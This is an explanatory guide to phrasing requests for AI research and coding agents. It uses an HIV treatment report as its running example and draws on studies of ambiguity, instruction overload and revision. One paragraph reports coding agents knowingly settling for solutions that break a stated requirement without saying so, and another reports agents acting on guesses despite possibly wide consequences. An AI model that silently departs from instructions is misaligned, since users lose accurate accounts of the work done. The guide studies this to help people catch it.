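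A person should also read and score a sample of the reports, then compare those scores with the model's. Mustahsan and colleagues assumed that their grader added little noise but did not test this. Their grader only had to check for a reference answer, which is much easier than deciding whether a long report adequately explains why patients stopped treatment.

### Cheaper checks

The official may be able to learn something without paying for complete runs. The table lists five options and how well existing evidence supports each.

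| Check | What it saves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare research plans | Almost the entire run | Planning is fast, but nobody has shown that plans predict differences between reports |
| Compare the first search queries | Most of the run | Plausible, but untested as a prediction |
| Limit the number of tool calls | Part of each run | Plausible, but the limit may change the wording effect |
| Use a fixed set of documents | Some repeated runs | Indirect support |
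| Grade each report several times | Some repeated runs | Supported by a measurement of grader noise in another task |

Plans are the quickest output to compare. In *Not Worth Another Token* (2026), a research agent's runs averaged 3,423 seconds (57 minutes), of which planning took 13 seconds. An official with access to the plans could collect 20 for each wording in less time than a single run. If 15 of the plans for the framed request include a search for success stories and only two of the original plans do, the framing sentence has changed the agent's plans.

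If the plans are identical, the official can't conclude that the sentence has no effect. Many agents keep the request in their context, so the sentence might still affect later steps. The agent may also abandon the plan after the first few pages.

First search queries come closer to what the agent does, but they also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two identical runs of a coding agent whose reasoning matched for 93 tokens and then diverged. One run began by searching a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. The official would therefore need to collect several first queries for each wording. First queries may also be a weak guide to the final answer. In the temperature experiment by Zhai and colleagues, random changes to search queries affected the answer about as much at the third step as at the first.

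A fixed set of documents removes changes to the web as a cause of variation. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this makes results more consistent. When they gave models the same papers to organise three times, one measure of quality varied by at most 0.43 points for any of the 12 models. Scores varied more when agents had to find the papers themselves. But agents can also make different choices while searching, so the comparison doesn't show how much a fixed collection would help an agent that still has to search.

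The official would need a search engine that runs over a stored collection of documents, and an agent that can use it. Saved results from earlier searches are not enough, because a new wording usually leads the agent to write new queries, which have no saved results. The collection should include documents found with every wording, because one built only from the original runs would lack pages that only the paraphrase leads to.

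A limit on tool calls makes each run shorter, but it also changes how the agent behaves. With five searches instead of 80, an agent may never recover from a poor start, which would exaggerate the effect of the wording. It might also stop before the wording has changed the course of its research. The official could apply the same limit to all wordings to find large problems, such as a missing region, but would need complete runs to measure the effect on normal reports.

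These checks are most useful for deciding which wordings to test with expensive full runs. The official could collect plans for six wordings, choose the two whose plans differ most, and run the agent five times on each. The permutation test remains valid as long as it uses only the reports from these new runs, because the official chose the wordings before seeing those reports.

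## Writing a request for a long task

Suppose the official's first draft contains an opinion and leaves out the region:

> "Home delivery of HIV medicines was clearly a success. Write a report on home delivery of HIV medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Which programmes offered it, and did their patients stay on treatment?"

The official can improve the draft by imagining a report that follows it but is useless to the ministry, then adding words that would rule that report out. The table lists each such change separately, with a grade for how well it is supported.

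| Change | Reading it excludes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Add "in sub-Saharan Africa, between March 2020 and December 2021" | A report mostly about American pharmacies | Tested on research agents |
| Replace "HIV medicines" with "antiretroviral therapy for people living with HIV" | A report that includes preventive pills for people without HIV | Tested on research agents |
| State the decision: whether to fund home delivery next year | A history of the pandemic response | Tested elsewhere, indirectly |
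| Ask for a comparison with clinic patients after 12 months | A list of retention figures with nothing to compare them with | Tested on research agents, with mixed results |
| Replace the opinion with a neutral question | A collection of success stories | Untested |
| Ask for figures from original studies | A report that relies on press releases | Vendor advice without published data |
| Ask for a short answer and a table | Twenty pages of prose | Vendor advice without published data |
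| Ask for a list of assumptions before the search | A wrong guess that the official discovers on page six | Tested elsewhere, indirectly |
| Say when to stop | A report that ends with the first four programmes | Untested |

### Scope, terms and purpose

Specifying the region and the exact term has the strongest support, because Wen and colleagues tested both on research agents. The researchers advise users to state these details first. Preferences still belong in the request, since the experiment's scores hardly reflected them.

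An official who has never heard of preventive HIV pills won't know to choose a term that excludes them. A plain description, such as "the medicines that people with HIV take every day to stay healthy", can also exclude them, because the agent can look up the technical name.

A vague phrase may do more harm than an omission. Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks. They report that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail completely could make the gap easier to notice. "In our region" is similarly vague, because only the official knows which region it means.

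In their tool-use tests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete task, but on only 60.5% of tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% with two missing. These drops partly result from how the team selected tasks. It used only tasks that the models could solve when complete, and chose half of the incomplete versions because agents consistently failed on them. It also discarded incomplete versions that were still valid tasks, such as a search for "all users" instead of users aged 18 to 34. The HIV request without a region is also a valid task, so these figures don't apply to it.

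The evidence for stating the purpose comes from a timing experiment in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which withheld one piece of information from an agent and supplied it partway through the task. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the information | Goal of the task | Data source to use |
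|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway through a run. Their numbers hardly support this, since supplying it 30% of the way through raised success by only 0.03 compared with never supplying it. Both columns favour giving information at the start. The samples are small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information. "Goal" here means what the agent should produce, which is not quite the same as the decision a report serves.

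### A neutral question and a list of assumptions

Deleting "clearly a success" removes the opinion, but "did their patients stay on treatment?" still invites a yes. A neutral version asks for a comparison that could go either way:

> "How did the share of patients still on treatment after 12 months compare between home delivery and clinic collection? Report better, equal and worse results."

"Why did home delivery fail?" would be just as leading as the original. If the official wants the agent to examine the opinion, they can write, "Our team believes that home delivery worked. Treat this as a claim to test."

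The official can also ask the agent to list its assumptions before it searches. This works best in products that wait for a reply or show a plan. In other products, the request can tell the agent to continue and repeat the assumptions at the top of the report.

The closest evidence comes from software. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave six models either complete descriptions of software problems or versions that GPT-4o had stripped of detail. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete descriptions when told only that it could ask questions, but 18% when told that questions were critical to success. With the stronger instruction, it asked unnecessarily about 3% of the complete descriptions. That instruction had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked anything, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost everything, including 93% of the complete descriptions.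 The official should therefore try the instruction once on the chosen product before relying on it.

Agents sometimes knowingly depart from an instruction. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes coding agents that consider a solution that meets a requirement, then settle for one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. When the agents had to report such choices and check each against the task description, their success rate on the first attempt rose by an average of about 5% on one benchmark and 7% on the hard part of another. An agent writing the HIV report might similarly use six-month retention figures because it found few for 12 months. The official would learn of this by asking the agent to list the instructions it didn't follow.

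### The complete request

With all the changes, the request might read:

> "We are deciding whether to fund home delivery of HIV treatment next year. Write a report on programmes in sub-Saharan Africa that delivered antiretroviral therapy to patients' homes between March 2020 and December 2021. Compare the share of their patients still on treatment after 12 months with that of patients who collected their medicines from clinics. Report better, equal and worse results, and say how each study defined 'on treatment'. Take figures from original studies where you can, and label any that come only from press releases. Begin with a half-page answer, then give a table with one row per programme. Before you search, list your assumptions about this request. If I do not reply, continue and repeat them at the top of the report. Stop when three searches in a row find no new programme. End with any instructions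 you could not follow, and up to half a page on important evidence from outside these limits."

The last instruction is needed because every limit also excludes evidence. A trial in Thailand, or one from 2015, might answer the ministry's question better than anything from Africa during the pandemic. Pick-up points might have kept as many patients on treatment at half the cost, which the ministry would want to know before it pays for couriers. The official can't ask for evidence they don't know exists, but they can let the agent include it. Stating the decision also helps the agent judge which evidence outside the limits is important.

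The stopping rule has a similar weakness, because three poor searches in a row would end the work early. If the report covers only a few programmes, the official should check the search queries.

### When more instructions stop helping

The complete request is several times as long as the first draft, and adding more could make the report worse. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and left out others, then checked whether the answers met each one. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote single answers without doing any research.

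In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. Without being told, a model will often put a summary at the top, but it is less likely to warn a traveller about the weather.

These guesses were less reliable than stated requirements. Compliance varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another for unstated requirements. After model updates, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write skimmable text, unless the prompt asked for it. An official who sends the same request every month should therefore state even the requirements that the agent currently meets by default.

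Yang and colleagues consider missing requirements less serious for ordinary users, because they need only one satisfactory response. This is true of a chatbot, but less so of a research agent, because each new attempt requires another long run.

Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem either. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

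Even so, stating a requirement in a crowded prompt was usually better than leaving it out. Omitting a requirement lowered compliance by 22.6 points on average. Compliance started at 99% at most, so omission left it at about 76% or lower, compared with 80 to 85% for a requirement stated as one of 19. Only requirements that the model would meet anyway are worth cutting.

The team also tried using programs to improve the prompts with 19 requirements. One searched for the best subset of requirements, which raised Llama's average compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Another rewrote the prompts, often grouping related requirements in a more logical order and sometimes dropping a few, and raised the average by 5.8 points. Good organisation may therefore help at least as much as brevity.

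The official can therefore leave out "use clear headings" and "write in a professional tone", but should keep the 12-month measure and the rule about press releases. If the request is still too long, the official should cut formatting instructions first, since they can add a missing table without another run.

### Repairing a report afterwards

If the report still misses something, the official can ask the agent to revise it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested how five research agents handle such requests. After each first report, a language model playing the user asked for one missing point, asked for a change of format, or told the agent to reflect and revise. The team then scored the new report against the full list of points a good report should cover.

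For each kind of feedback, the table shows how often the agents added the missing point and what share of the points already covered got a lower score afterward.

| Agent | Missing point added | Damaged after adding a point | Damaged after a format change | Damaged after "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
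| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

According to the paper's summary, agents damaged 16–28% of the earlier content, or 16–27% in the version Chen and colleagues published at ACL 2026. This range matches the agents' individual averages over all three kinds of feedback. When the user asked for a missing point, the average damage was higher, at 31%. If the official asks for a paragraph on Malawi, the agent will probably add it, but the section on Uganda may lose its retention figures.

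Inconsistent grading may account for some of this damage, but not most of it. When a separate model with a search tool revised reports from two of the agents to add a missing point, only about 10% of the earlier points lost marks.

After a request to add a missing point, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell, by 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the agent and benchmark. Perplexity's agent did worst when told only to reflect and revise, returning a report with no citations 68% of the time.

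Chen and colleagues also tried turning the user's feedback into a step-by-step edit plan. For OpenAI's agent, this reduced the damage from 29.6% to 16.1% on a sample of 75 questions, and the separate revision model reduced it to 10.7%. But the share of claims supported by their citations fell more with both fixes, by 26 points with the edit plan and 30 with the separate model, compared with 22 without a fix.

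Revisions did less damage when the feedback named several missing points at once, so the official should send all corrections together. Repeated rounds of revision can also undo earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent had added 90% of the missing points the user requested after its first revision, but the fourth version of the report contained only 66% of all the points requested by then.

A safer approach, though the study didn't test it, is to keep the first report, ask for the missing section separately and paste it in. But a report about the wrong region has little worth keeping, so the official should correct the request and start a new run.

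### Other long tasks and more capable agents

The advice to state what only the user knows applies to software as well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how many of the shortened problems the models solved when they had to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more than when they couldn't ask. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete descriptions, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. These figures may overstate how much asking questions helped, because the simulated user could also name the files to change, and the complete descriptions didn't necessarily include that information.

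Stronger models needed the file locations less. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 61% of problems without them and 67% with them, while the weaker Deepseek-v2 solved 5% without them and 13% with them. The models chose when to ask for the locations, so the problems in the two groups may have differed. Still, it makes sense to tell a capable agent what the result must do and let it find the files, just as the official can leave the search queries to a research agent.

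A more capable agent might also act on a misreading more thoroughly. If it assumes the official means the United States, it may find more pharmacies and produce better tables, which would make the mistake harder to spot. Some evidence supports this. When Claude Sonnet 4 lacked information and couldn't ask, it explored more of the code and tried several solutions, which cost so much that the team tested it on only 100 of the 500 problems. The study doesn't separate useful exploration from work in the wrong direction.

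Agents also act on guesses when mistakes could be serious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent configurations on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction left the target unclear. Signs that an action could have wide consequences only weakly affected their behaviour.

Stronger models are often better at noticing and filling gaps in a request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 software projects based on paid freelance jobs. Each model questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. The models that understood the client's requirements best also tended to deliver the most working projects, with a correlation of 0.89. GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures and passed all the tests on 67% of the projects.

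Two of the weaker models also attempted the projects with no client contact and with complete requirements.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First request only | 6% | 5% |
| First request and answers from the client | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

With complete requirements, both models passed more projects than GPT-6 Astra did when it had to ask, although the differences are within the margin of error. The result also partly reflects the strictness of the tests, which required exact input and output formats that an agent could hardly guess. Although more capable agents are better at finding information and asking questions, they still have to be told which region the official is responsible for.
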